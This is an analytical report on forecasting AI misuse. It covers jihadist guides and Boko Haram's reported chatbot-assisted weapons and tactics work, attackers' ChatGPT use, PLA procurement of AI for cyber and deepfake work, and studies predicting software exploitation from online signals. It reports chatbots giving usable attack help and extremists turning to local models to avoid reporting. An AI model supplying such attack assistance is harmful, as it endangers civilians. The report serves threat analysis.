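ISKP's official endorsement came nearly two years after the first supporters' guide. Broekaert and Clarke found that the Islamic State adopted earlier technologies in the same order. Supporters or fighters tried something, and official publications approved it once it seemed to work. ISKP had also reportedly been running AI courses for its propagandists since 2023, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a report by the American think tank CSIS. Official statements therefore came too late to warn of the first use of AI, although they may still come before wider use among followers.

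The Nigerian case is the most serious challenge to the view that jihadists use AI mainly for propaganda. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram's two main factions, one of which is aligned with the Islamic State. She published her findings in July 2026, and HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises them.

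Former members of the Islamic State faction said foreign operatives repeatedly gave in-person training between 2023 and 2025, including one session for about 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. The trainers brought laptops and helped set up accounts. Both factions created specialist units that queried chatbots and passed the answers to commanders, while ordinary fighters generally had no access. Interviewees said AI helped identify captured equipment, troubleshoot weapons, refine explosives and review attacks that had gone badly. One recalled that the group had lost 60 of 200 fighters in an attack and learned with AI's help that sending only 20 sometimes made sense.

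If these accounts are right, AI was useful in both factions' operations. Both also committed people, equipment and money to it, which suggests they expected it to help. But Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the groups' abilities, and she does not claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. A commander who had just lost 60 fighters might have reconsidered his tactics without a chatbot. Former members may also misremember dates or credit AI with what they learned from experience. Seized laptops or AI companies' account records could settle some of these questions.

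Even so, the interviews show how little public messages can reveal. ISKP's bulletin mentioned translation and persuasion, while another part of the same movement was reportedly already using AI for weapons and tactics. If official guidance omits attack planning, that should barely lower the forecast probability that a group will use AI for it, since the group has good reason to leave it out. The interviews also gave no advance warning, because Juelich published them about three years after the first reported training.

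### AI in attacks and plots

Records from individual cases show a similar pattern. Investigators found that the 18-year-old Vienna suspect had ChatGPT logs containing violent fantasies and questions about making and storing explosives, but they found no imminent plot. A 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT before stabbing classmates in May 2025. VOX-Pol, a research network on online extremism, also lists documented AI use in the attacks in Las Vegas, at Florida State University, in Palm Springs and in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. None of those four attacks was jihadist, and all but Tumbler Ridge happened in the first half of 2025.

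At least five of these cases, including the Vienna arrest, came before ISKP's June bulletin, so the bulletin could not have prompted them. Unofficial guides were already circulating, but nothing in these accounts shows that any of the attackers had read one. A simpler explanation is that the attackers used chatbots because many people their age did.

The Delhi bombing is the clearest case in which the wider movement's messages about AI came before the alleged use of it. In May 2026, India's National Investigation Agency charged a cell that it linked to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, alleging that a member had used both YouTube and ChatGPT to research explosives. The al-Qaeda-linked guide to chatbots had appeared by the end of 2024, but this does not show that the cell used it. It is also hard to say what ChatGPT added, because the member allegedly used YouTube too.

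DW quotes a December 2025 analysis that found a notable rise that year in incidents where extremists used AI to plan, research or prepare attacks. Some rise was almost inevitable. If the share of young adults who use chatbots doubles, the share of young plotters with chatbot records will probably rise too, even if AI helps none of them. Investigators have also learned to look for such records. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW to expect many more attacks that involve AI in some way, but not necessarily more attacks overall or more successful ones. A forecaster should therefore separately count the cases where AI supplied something the plotter lacked.

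Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that monitors extremists online, sent more than 2,300 requests modelled on real terrorist use to 27 AI models and judged 32% of the answers usable. Help is therefore often available, but a usable answer may repeat what a determined person could find elsewhere, and the person still has to act on it.

### Early warning or exaggerated alarm

Some analysts treat the guides as an early warning. Nunez-Guerra sees ISKP's bulletin as part of a strategic effort to build new technology into the organisation, and urges platforms and security agencies to prepare for the changes it encourages. In this view, a guide matters because it spreads knowledge from a few enthusiasts to many followers. It can do this even if its writers understand AI poorly, because readers can learn the rest by using the tools.

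Broekaert and Clarke argue against assuming that terrorists will quickly turn every new technology into a deadly weapon. They say earlier warnings about virtual and augmented reality failed to account for how the Islamic State adopts technology. They note that a Finnish security company claimed in 2018 to have firm proof that the group was considering replacing suicide bombers with driverless vehicles, but that no such attack has followed. They also found little evidence that AI propaganda had increased the group's audience, its recruitment or the number of people moving towards violence. Supporters' hopes for AI therefore exceed the evidence most in recruitment.

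Terrorist groups may be slow to change their methods, according to CSIS, because failed experiments can expose them or waste scarce resources. CSIS expects AI to make low-level attackers modestly more competent. Guns and several types of bomb already accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks over the past decade. That is a sensible base rate for attack methods, but it is less useful for forecasting how groups will plan. A group can keep to guns and bombs while using AI to plan its tactics and review its mistakes, as former Boko Haram members described.

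Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism laws for the British government, also thought the gains might be "incremental rather than dramatic", and Computer Weekly reports that he expected them to matter more to lone attackers than to organised groups. Juelich's interviews cast doubt on whether lone attackers would benefit more. An organised group has experienced fighters who can judge and test a chatbot's advice, while a lone beginner may not notice a mistake. Cisco Talos found that skilled hackers have the same advantage.

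The two readings are closer than they first appear. Broekaert and Clarke say supporters' discussions of how they use AI are among the most valuable intelligence available before AI-enabled attacks. They also think it almost certain that more Islamic State-inspired attackers and would-be attackers will seek personalised advice from chatbots. That prediction is probably right, but it is hard to score because it gives no starting count or single date, and it would come true even if the advice were useless.

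ISKP's bulletin telling members to learn AI should barely change a forecast of whether AI is useful for attacks, because its likelihood ratio is close to 1. By June 2025 nearly every kind of organisation was giving its members the same advice, and a media arm short of translators would have done so whether or not AI could help anyone attack. Training sessions with instructors and laptops are much harder to explain by general interest in AI or a need for translation. Evidence of such sessions, especially from defectors and seized devices, would therefore give analysts better early warning.

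### What attackers disclose about themselves

Talk is a better guide to an individual's intentions. Threat assessors call it "leakage" when someone tells another person about a plan to do harm. *Bombing Alone* (2014), a study of 119 lone-actor terrorists by Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert, found that in nearly two-thirds of cases the person had told family or friends that they intended to take part in terrorism-related activity. Someone who says they plan an attack may be boasting, but relatives and friends are right to take it seriously.

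The study began with known terrorists, so its finding does not show that most people who make threats will attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 10,000 members of an extremist chat group will attempt an attack within a year. If 60% of those attackers announce it and 1% of other members make similar threats, the likelihood ratio is 60. That is a far stronger signal than any in the ransomware example, yet someone who makes a threat has only about a 0.6% chance of attempting an attack that year.

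Asking a chatbot about explosives shows much more about a person's interest than their ability. A teenager who asks may get a wrong answer or be unable to follow a correct one. CSIS notes that untrained attackers often fail because of stress, inexperience or poor organisation, and a better answer removes none of these problems. Many such conversations could help the police find dangerous people but still leave a forecaster unsure when AI will make their attacks more deadly.

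People have also disclosed their plans to chatbots. OpenAI had flagged the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations before the shooting in February 2026, and Broekaert and Clarke cite reporting that employees had raised alarms months earlier. OpenAI had long warning of one person's intent and failed to act on it adequately. Such warnings may become rarer among committed jihadists. By April 2026 some Islamic State supporters on Rocket.Chat were recommending models that run on a user's own computer, because no company could then report their questions to the police. Forecasts of which tools they will choose, based on their fear of surveillance, may be more accurate than forecasts of what they will achieve, based on their hopes for AI.

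## Military procurement and doctrine in state programs

Armies cannot plan for AI entirely in secret, because they need outside companies to build much of what they want. China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) invites many of those companies to bid through public notices, and researchers have studied its documents more closely than those of any other state program discussed here. Unlike an extremist magazine, a procurement notice is written for suppliers, so an army has a practical reason to describe its needs accurately. If it doesn't, it will probably receive the wrong product.

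A plan usually passes through five steps before troops rely on the result.

| Step | Typical evidence | What it proves | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Speeches, official plans, military journals | Leaders want the armed forces to use AI | Which systems, and when |
| Request for proposal (RFP) | Public notice inviting bids | A unit has described a need and is looking for a supplier | Whether anyone can meet the need |
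| Contract award | Notice naming the winner, often with a price | The army has agreed to pay and the supplier to deliver | Whether the product works |
| Trial | Research papers, accounts of pilots and exercises | Somebody in the army has tried it | Whether the army will keep it |
| Fielding | Regular use by ordinary units | The army trusts the system enough to issue it | Whether it improves real operations |

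Even fielding a system does not show that it is useful in operations. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so the PLA could have an AI targeting system for years before anyone learned whether it helps in battle. Hacking and propaganda are different because states carry them out in peacetime.

### Doctrine gives a direction but no date

Chinese leaders describe military modernisation as a move from machinery to networks and data, and then to "intelligentization", the use of AI and related technologies in war. Xi Jinping urged the PLA to speed up this last phase in a 2017 speech, and later official plans repeated the goal. But the PLA has released no official guidance on how it would fight such a war, and *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) describes its definitions of the term as purposefully vague. A forecaster who heard the speech could have predicted more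 spending on AI, but not what the PLA would buy or when.

The PLA's spending on AI was visible in procurement records by 2020. *Harnessed Lightning*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), analyses 343 AI-related equipment contracts drawn from more than 66,000 of that year's records. One year's records can't show whether the speech led to those contracts or whether the PLA would have signed them anyway.

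Doctrine also includes promises about what AI will not do. The PLA's newspaper has said for years that AI cannot replace commanders, but Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that the PLA can keep this promise. Such promises are easy to make and don't bind the PLA, so they should barely lower a forecast that commanders will hand some decisions to AI.

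### What the PLA requests in public

Requests for proposals are far more specific than doctrine. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model given standard instructions to find these in a larger set of procurement documents. The model also translated the requests and extracted the main details. They then read a large subset themselves, referring to the Chinese originals. They concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence, surveillance and targeting, and left most robots, vehicles, chips and satellites for later studies.

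Many of the requests were for decision support systems, which gather information and help commanders choose what to do. Some would predict unrest and political tension from news and social media, and another would control more than 80 aircraft at once. Probasco and colleagues suggest that decision support may appeal to the PLA partly because it does not trust its own officers' judgement. Most targeting requests concerned finding and tracking objects. The PLA showed persistent interest in detecting ships, submarines and satellites, areas where it wants to offset American advantages.

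Other requests were closer to the hacking and deception described in earlier sections. One was for a system to produce deepfakes from a searchable library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages. Others were for tools to model how opinions spread through online networks, to simulate social engineering (tricking people into revealing secrets) and to test the strength of encryption. Many of the cyber requests were for routine work, such as spotting unusual traffic on the PLA's own networks.

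The figure of 9,000 could be too high or too low as a measure of the PLA's interest in AI. The researchers used a broad definition that includes virtual reality and data collection, and they tended to include requests when it was unclear whether they involved AI. In requests about space, "algorithm" may refer to ordinary orbit calculations, and the Chinese word for "target" may just mean an object to detect. But the figure also leaves out classified requests, which the PLA does not publish. The researchers chose not to count requests by technique or task, so their account of the PLA's priorities rests on their judgement. Outsiders can't easily check the examples, because the requests are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually.

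The classified work missing from the public record is probably very different from the published work. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA publishes such detailed requests partly to attract companies outside the traditional defence industry. If so, the requests mainly cover what the PLA can't get from its usual suppliers, and a project that a trusted contractor can handle in secret may never appear in them. A state can hide an entire program, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons. Finding no public request for a particular AI hacking tool should therefore barely lower the probability that China is building one.

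### Why a request is still only a wish

A request for proposals (RFP) is stronger evidence of what an army intends than a speech, because staff have to write a specification and find a budget, and the army reveals its weaknesses to any foreign analyst who reads the notice. But the PLA can cancel a request or reject every bid, and many of the budgets are small. Probasco and colleagues infer that many requests are for prototypes and that the PLA may have low expectations for each one. They found no requests for major weapons systems.

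A single procurement request adds little to a forecast, but many similar requests can add a lot. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of requests lead to a contract, half of those contracts produce something that works in a trial, and the PLA fields 30% of what works. One request then has about a 10% chance of leading to a fielded system (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). If 20 units make similar requests and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one system is fielded is about 89%.

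Treating the projects as independent probably overstates the chance that at least one will succeed. If all 20 need the same scarce combat data, they may all fail together, and that chance could be much closer to 10%. A forecaster therefore needs to know what the projects have in common as well as how many there are.

### What contract awards add

An award is stronger evidence because a supplier has agreed to deliver and the army has agreed to pay. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. Of the 3,789 organisations that bid, 1,560 won at least one contract. The 2,090 notices that gave a value totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its military, so these public contracts are a tiny part of the total.

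Calculating a success rate requires matching each award to its own request. Dividing 2,857 awards by 9,000 requests gives just under a third, but this figure is unreliable because the PLA may issue several notices for one project and may not publish every award, and some of the awards in early 2023 must have been for requests from 2022.

The number of awards grew steadily. The PLA published 1,039 between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a 20% increase, though McFaul and colleagues put it at 16%. The value of the contracts rose by 12.5%. Some contracts from January to April 2023 are missing, so comparing the two full years would exaggerate the growth. The PLA can also gain more than the size of a small contract suggests, since a unit may need little money to adapt a model that a commercial company has already paid to train.

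Eleven of the 15 biggest contract winners were established suppliers, either state-owned enterprises or research institutions tied to the defence sector. However, companies that reported no state ownership made up nearly three-quarters of the 338 suppliers with at least two contracts. A second contract could mean that the first product worked, as a renewed subscription could for a dark AI tool, but a forecaster would need to know that the army had reordered the same product rather than bought something unrelated.

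### What Chinese experts doubt

Bresnick looked for Chinese experts' views of these difficulties. Of 130 Chinese-language journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022, 59 discussed barriers to developing or using it. PLA affiliates wrote only 20 of the 59. Engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16, academics outside the PLA wrote 12, and the other 11 had various or unknown authors. The articles are therefore better evidence of what Chinese defence experts thought than of what officers thought.

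Many of the authors did not trust the technology. They feared that commanders would reject advice from a system that could not explain itself, and that people might lose control of AI weapons and escalate a war by accident. Data was another worry. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the military still kept some of its data on paper and seldom digitised it. Others pointed out that China has no recent combat data to train AI on, and that its exercises lack the scale and intensity of a real war. Authors who wrote about testing complained of high costs and missing standards, and doubted that anyone could test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face.

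These doubts deserve some weight because the authors were writing for other Chinese experts and could damage their careers by criticising the PLA. Bresnick considered this risk serious enough to count recommendations for improvement as signs of weakness too. But pessimism can be self-serving. The vice chairman of a sensor industry alliance wrote that Chinese sensors lagged well behind the best foreign ones, and also wanted the state to fund sensor companies. Chinese experts may also be too pessimistic about China's relative position, since an earlier CSET study found that they tend to overestimate American military AI.

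The PLA published its thousands of AI requests in the two years after these articles, so experts' doubts were a poor guide to whether it would try to buy AI. They are probably a better guide to which uses will come late. A translation tool can make mistakes and still save time, while a targeting system with the same error rate could kill the army's own soldiers. Some requests were for collecting and storing ocean data, which suggests the PLA is also trying to fix the data shortage its experts described.

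Better models have not removed doubts within the People's Liberation Army (PLA) about using AI. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published in late 2025, covers debates about DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download. Experts at a PLA artillery academy thought its R1 model was too large for small drones. The more compact V3 fitted better but reasoned less deeply and sometimes gave unstable or dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Other evaluations used samples too small to give much confidence in their results. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, finds that many PLA decision-makers are starting to recognise that integrating AI will be hard and could create weaknesses an enemy could exploit.

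### Purchases of commercial language models

*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) describes PLA requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and other Chinese companies. McFaul and Bresnick promised a fuller study of these purchases. In November, two committees of the US House of Representatives published more examples, which IANS summarises in *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). The table combines dated requests from both sources.

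| Date | What the PLA wanted |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | GLM models, from the company Zhipu, on a military office network |
| March 2025 | A cyber range, where staff practise attack and defence, that works with DeepSeek and other models |
| August 2025 | Translation, document writing and image comparison with a DeepSeek model |
| January 2026 | Servers for a command system, able to run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen |
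| May 2026 | Four families of Chinese models on a network with no internet access, to develop software and AI agents |

McFaul and Bresnick also describe requests to use DeepSeek for coordinating unmanned vehicles and for "psychological attack". Because these requests specify a model and a task, they are much easier to turn into forecasts than a general call for intelligentization. They also show an interest in agents, though five examples chosen by other people can't establish a trend.

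The examples may also overlap. The House committees cite a notice dated 10 July for a cyber range with "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", and McFaul and Bresnick quote the same two phrases from the March 2025 request. The PLA may have advertised one project twice, so a forecaster should not assume these are two separate signals. Journalists and researchers also read many of the same notices. Jamestown found dozens of documents naming DeepSeek in six months, on a platform that carries around 25,000 notices a day. A Reuters article in BusinessWorld reported a dozen such tenders but could not verify all of Jamestown's. The two accounts partially check one set of notices and should not be counted as independent evidence that the PLA wants DeepSeek.

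Hardware requests help show whether a unit can run the models it wants. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory requested 16 Nvidia H100 chips for research with DeepSeek and Qwen models. The United States requires companies to have a licence to export these chips to China. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, but they could not tell how much of it the PLA obtained. A request for restricted chips is good evidence that a unit wants computing power and has not found enough elsewhere. If the unit never gets the chips, the request may be a reason to expect delay.

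Research papers and patents can reveal work that does not appear in tenders. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, which found that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese systems for defence. This shows that the researchers were trying out the American models' outputs and expected the models to be worth copying, but a paper or patent can describe a system that no unit ever adopts.

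### How long a request takes to become a fielded system

Many of the RFPs in the CSET study gave suppliers three to six months from signing the contract to finish the project. Suppliers can miss that deadline, and the army also needs time to compare bids before the contract and to test the product, connect it to other systems and train people after delivery. Three to six months is therefore closer to a minimum than an average for the time from request to fielding. Probasco and colleagues did not measure adoption and had no information on how well the requested systems performed.

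DeepSeek's history gives a rough idea of how quickly the PLA can start using a model. The company released R1 in January 2025. By 23 March, about two months later, the *South China Morning Post* was reporting that the PLA had begun using DeepSeek's latest models in non-combat roles and was exploring whether they could help in combat, according to FDD's *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025). Most of the dated requests for DeepSeek came later, so they gave no warning of this first use.

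Military procurement of AI models lags behind their use because a unit can download an open model and try it without a tender. The unit needs a contract only when it wants servers, a secure installation or a tailored product. A request for proposals for a commercial model may therefore mean that some part of the army has already tried the model and wants more of it. By contrast, a request for a new radar or drone is more likely to come well before anyone in the army can use the product.

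Later steps are harder to date. The security company Recorded Future (2025) judged in June 2025 that the PLA had likely bought generative AI for intelligence work. Jamestown reported several months later that pilots were under way in some cases. In November 2026 the House committees had still not identified any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. More than a year and a half after the first reports, the public record contains fast trials and use in support roles, but no confirmed use in combat or hacking. Secrecy could explain the lack of confirmed use as easily as slow progress could.

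The wait for a capable model is also getting shorter. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest downloadable model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld five months earlier. If the PLA can download such a model, its procurement schedule no longer determines when it gets the ability. The remaining delays come from hardware, secure networks, training and permission to use the model.

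Researchers could measure lead times better by following individual systems. They would record when the PLA first requested a system, who won the contract and when the supplier delivered it, then search for the same system in research papers and coverage of exercises. They would also have to save each PLA procurement notice when it appeared, since the notices can vanish from the internet.

### When military adoption counts as misuse

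One objection is that an army's use of AI is not in itself misuse. The United States, Israel and Ukraine all use AI to help commanders interpret information, and PLA systems that forecast fog at sea or draft medical records threaten nobody. Even a submarine detector may be purely defensive. Forecasters who count every military purchase as misuse will predict a lot of misuse but learn almost nothing about harm.

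The objection is right about definitions, but the forecasting method does not depend on them. A forecaster can estimate how requests, awards and trials change the probability of an event whether or not the event is wrongful. The forecaster does need to define the event separately from the purchase. "The PLA will adopt AI for cyber operations by 2028" mixes network defence, training and attacks on foreign hospitals. Two better questions would be whether the PLA will field a language model in a command system by the end of 2027, and whether a PLA unit will use a language model to break into a foreign civilian network by the same date.

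The same signal can have very different likelihood ratios for these two events. The request for servers to run DeepSeek and Qwen in a command system is strong evidence for the first and almost no evidence about the second. The cyber range bears more directly on the second, but armies also use ranges to train defenders. Deepfake systems are harder to judge. The CSET study includes a request for portable ones for use in Tibet, where the likely audience is civilians in peacetime. A forecaster who counts that as misuse should write down the reason before seeing whether the PLA deploys them.

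Public requests may also point to the wrong model or the wrong agency. Chinese state-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude in the 2025 espionage campaign described earlier, six months after a PLA unit asked for a cyber range built around DeepSeek. The request was consistent with a growing interest in AI for hacking, but nobody could have used it to predict which model the hackers would choose.

### Other traces from North Korea and I-Soon

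North Korea publishes no comparable tenders, so outsiders depend on defectors, informants and its hackers' mistakes. In March 2025 Daily NK, a Seoul-based news site with sources inside the country, reported that the regime had created Research Center 227 within its military intelligence agency to work on AI hacking. A dedicated unit takes scarce specialists away from other work, so its existence would be good evidence of intent. But the claim came from an anonymous source through one outlet, and later articles that repeat it add no evidence. The unit's creation would be a poor guide to when North Korea first benefits from AI, because North Korean operatives need only a commercial chatbot to help them hold engineering jobs abroad.

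In February 2024 someone posted online the internal files of I-Soon, a private Chinese company that hacked for government customers. The files included staff chats, contracts, sales material and information about victims, and were far more detailed than the PLA's public notices. An analyst can use such files to compare what a contractor promised with what it delivered, which the PLA's notices don't allow. Employees' complaints also revealed problems that a supplier would be likely to leave out of a bid.

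The leaked I-Soon files are too old to show how Chinese contractors use today's AI agents. Analysts can't count on another leak, but they can decide in advance what to look for in one. Bills for model access, complaints about AI tools and repeat orders from the same customer would be better evidence that AI is useful in operations than brochures advertising it.

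## How well such signals predicted earlier attacks and weapons

For most of the signals described so far, nobody has counted how often the expected event followed. Researchers have done this for the older question of whether attackers will use a newly published software flaw. Each flaw gets a public identification number, people mention that number online, and security companies later record attacks that use the flaw. Researchers can therefore count both false alarms and correct warnings.

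Their studies mostly report precision, the share of warnings that prove correct, and recall, the share of real events that forecasters warned about. A forecaster can usually raise one by lowering the other. For example, warning about every flaw gives perfect recall, but hardly any of the warnings will be correct.

### Posts that mention software flaws

For *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of Social Media* (2015), Sabottke, Suciu and Dumitras collected 287,717 tweets, posted between February 2014 and January 2015, that named a flaw by its number. They used these tweets and public data about the flaws to train a classifier, a program that sorts cases into groups. To learn which flaws attackers had used, they searched the security company Symantec's descriptions of the attacks its products detect. They found 77 of 5,865 flaws there, a base rate of 1.3%.

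The standard severity score for software flaws was a poor predictor, with a precision below 9% at any cut-off. Adding tweets made the predictions much better. In a simulation, a live system that read one tweet at a time reached 45% precision and warned of attacks a median of two days before Symantec first recorded them. Attackers may have started earlier than Symantec noticed, so the true lead time was probably shorter. For about a fifth of the exploited flaws, the first tweet came after Symantec's record.

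The study shows recall only in graphs. Almukaynizi later read the values off one graph and put precision at about 30% when the classifier identified 20% of the exploited flaws, and at 10% when it identified 70%.

Most of this evidence came from defenders. The people who tweeted about flaws included security companies, system administrators and victims as well as hackers, and some of the most informative accounts belonged to computer repairers who posted about viruses they found in their shops. The word "patch" helped identify real attacks because people urged others to install a fix once attacks had begun, whereas "0day" was mainly a sign of published demonstrations. Tweets are also easy to fake. In a simulation, an adversary who copied the wording of genuine warnings cut the classifier's precision to about 30%. In 2015, the basic Twitter accounts needed for such a campaign cost less than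 $300.

A 2017 study by Almukaynizi and colleagues, which Almukaynizi expanded in a dissertation, comes closer to measuring what adversaries themselves say. It covers 12,598 software flaws published in 2015 and 2016 and checks which ones were mentioned on any of more than 120 dark-web and restricted sites. It also uses an archive of demonstration exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) and data from the Zero Day Initiative, which pays researchers to report flaws. The likelihood ratios below are calculated from the study's counts.

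| Where the flaw appeared | Flaws | Used in real attacks | Share used | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National database of all flaws | 12,598 | 306 | 2.4% | 1 |
| Archive of demonstration exploits | 799 | 74 | 9% | 4.1 |
| Zero Day Initiative | 824 | 95 | 12% | 5.2 |
| Dark-web and restricted sites | 378 | 52 | 14% | 6.4 |

Flaws mentioned on dark-web sites were therefore much more likely to be attacked, but about 86% of them had no recorded attack. The ratio is only slightly higher than the ratio for a program that serves defenders, so criminals' choice of flaws to discuss may have added little to what security researchers already knew.

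The dark-web ratio probably overstates how well mentions forecast attacks, because it counts mentions made after attacks had begun. More than 60% of the exploited flaws with dated attacks were first mentioned on the dark web within 100 days before or after the attack. The rest were first mentioned later, up to 18 months after the attack. Mentions that follow an attack can still help defenders decide what to fix.

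Finding no mention of a flaw was even less informative. Only 17% of the exploited flaws appeared on the monitored sites. The absence of a mention has a likelihood ratio of about 0.85, so it should barely lower a forecast that the flaw will be exploited. The lack of a market for AI hacking tools raised the same problem, but there were no counts to measure it.

The average combines communities with different rates. Attackers used six of the 13 flaws mentioned in Russian, but 12 of the 112 mentioned in Chinese. Thirteen flaws are too few for a reliable rate, but the gap is a reason to estimate separate likelihood ratios for different forums when there is enough data.

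Almukaynizi also tested a classifier as a forecaster would have to use it, training it on earlier flaws and testing it on later ones. Of its warnings, 45% were correct, and it caught 35% of the exploited flaws. With a lower threshold for warnings, it caught 90% of the exploited flaws and wrongly flagged 13% of the others. But only 1.2% of the flaws in this test counted as exploited, so only about one warning in 13 would be correct at that threshold. Among 10,000 flaws, the classifier would catch 108 of the 120 exploited ones and raise about 1,280 false alarms.

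Only four of the flaws in this test had been mentioned on the dark web, so it provides almost no evidence about the value of criminals' posts. A separate test used 32 exploited flaws that had been mentioned there. Adding the dark-web data raised precision from 23% to 67%, while recall stayed at about 38%. However, the classifier learned from later flaws before classifying earlier ones, which is impossible in real forecasting.

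### Prices and discussion in a Russian market

Sales should be better evidence than mentions, since a seller has to deliver a product. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (Allodi, 2017) covers a Russian-language criminal market, whose administrators screened new members, from July 2010 to April 2017. Sellers there offered 89 exploits for 57 flaws in software from Microsoft, Adobe and Oracle. Of the 78 exploits that had been on sale long enough to assess, 66 targeted flaws that Symantec had seen attackers use on a large scale.

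That is 85%, compared with 2.4% of all published flaws in the dark-web study. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the market concentrated on widely used software that Symantec covered well. But the gap is so large that a sale in this market was a much stronger signal than a mention on an average site.

The market's rules help explain why. Administrators checked new members and punished sellers who cheated, and most sellers let the market hold the buyer's money until the deal was complete. Allodi also left out sellers the market had banned. Buyers of dark AI in 2023 had far less protection, so the success of this market's sellers does not make WormGPT's advertisements more credible. A forecaster should ask how a market treats fraud before giving weight to what people sell there.

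Allodi also compared exploits within the market. Among exploits for flaws of similar severity, those whose advertisements drew twice as many replies had roughly twice the odds of large-scale use, and those priced twice as high had about half the odds. These estimates are imprecise because only 12 of the exploits went unused. Still, a high price may mean that few criminals can afford an exploit, so a forecaster who takes it as a sign that the exploit is powerful and attacks are coming could be misled.

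The study does not show that discussion or a low price causes attacks. Successful attacks may prompt people to reply to an advertisement, and Allodi did not establish whether the sale or the first attack came earlier. The results therefore support using market activity to judge which tools are in wide use, but provide little evidence of how much warning it gives before attacks.

### Forecasting attacks on particular companies

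The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, tried to predict attacks rather than the use of flaws. Its CAUSE program aimed to forecast and detect attacks hours to weeks earlier than existing methods, according to IARPA's *Cyber-attack Automated Unconventional Sensor Environment (CAUSE) Program Overview*. Federal News Network's *Forecasting cyber attacks not a rainy day goal for Intel community* quotes IARPA's Jason Matheny on the signals it hoped to use, including attackers' chatter, their web searches and black-market prices for zero-days. Companies in the program supplied records of real attack attempts that researchers could check their forecasts against.

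*DARKMENTION* (Almukaynizi, Marin and colleagues, 2018) described one of the resulting systems. The system searched more than 400 forums and markets for mentions of flaws, and learned rules linking those mentions to attacks on two companies. A rule might be that when users of certain forums mention a particular product, a malicious email has a 40% to 50% chance of reaching one of the companies exactly three days later. The posts did not have to mention the company. The system's warnings came an average of three days before attacks.

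The researchers report that the system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, beat a random baseline by an average of 45% for one company and 57% for the other. The underlying counts are less impressive. The totals below are for a defence company between July and September 2017.

| | DARKMENTION | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 174 | about 73 |
| Attacks caught, out of 113 | 41 | about 21 |
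| Precision | 24% | about 29% |
| Recall | 36% | about 19% |

The system caught almost twice as many attacks as the baseline, but it issued more than twice as many warnings and a smaller share of them were correct. The baseline used no dark web data and issued warnings at random, with each day's number drawn from how often attacks had occurred in the past. The baseline had the higher F1 score in three of the 17 tests across both companies. A warning counted only if it had the right type of attack and the right day. Even with this strict scoring, most of the system's advantage for this company seems to have come from issuing more warnings.

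A second CAUSE team tested a wider range of sources in *Discovering Signals from Web Sources to Predict Cyber Attacks* (Goyal, Hossain and colleagues, 2018). Its 285 signals came from dark-web sites, Twitter, security blogs, records of software flaws, and decoy computers set up to attract attackers. With the team's better type of model, the best signal for each of the six combinations of company and attack type gave an F1 score between 43 and 65 out of 100. Four of these six signals came from Twitter and one from the dark web. With a simpler type of model, past attack counts alone did better than any outside signal in two of the six cases.

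These results probably overstate how well a forecaster would do. If someone tests 285 signals and reports the best, some will look good by luck. One sign of this is that flaws in Red Hat software seemed to help predict attacks on a company that used Microsoft products. The best signals also differed between the two companies, so a signal that worked for one organisation might not work for another.

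### What happened when researchers checked earlier results

In *Predicting Exploitation of Disclosed Software Vulnerabilities Using Open-source Data*, Bullough and colleagues (2017) repeated key parts of earlier studies and found that shared mistakes in method had made the predictions look more accurate than they were. The results depended heavily on the choice of training and test data. According to Almukaynizi, Bullough and colleagues considered the existing methods based on social media too inaccurate to help organisations decide which flaws to fix.

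A common mistake is to train a classifier on data from after the attacks it is supposed to predict. A classifier trained on flaws from December and tested on attacks from March of the same year may already have learned which products attackers favoured that year. Sabottke and colleagues mixed their data this way for most tests, explaining that one year of data was too little to separate clearly into past and future. The same problem arises when forecasters test AI signals on cases they already know. Someone who remembers that state hackers used AI agents in September 2025 will find hints of it in posts from that spring.

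Changes in the base rate can also make an accurate method fail. An earlier team, using data from 1991 to 2007, had predicted with 87.5% precision which flaws would get a demonstration exploit. Sabottke and colleagues could not reproduce that result for 2014. More than half of the flaws in the earlier data had such exploits, compared with 6.2% in the 2014 data, and people had begun publishing exploits in many more places.

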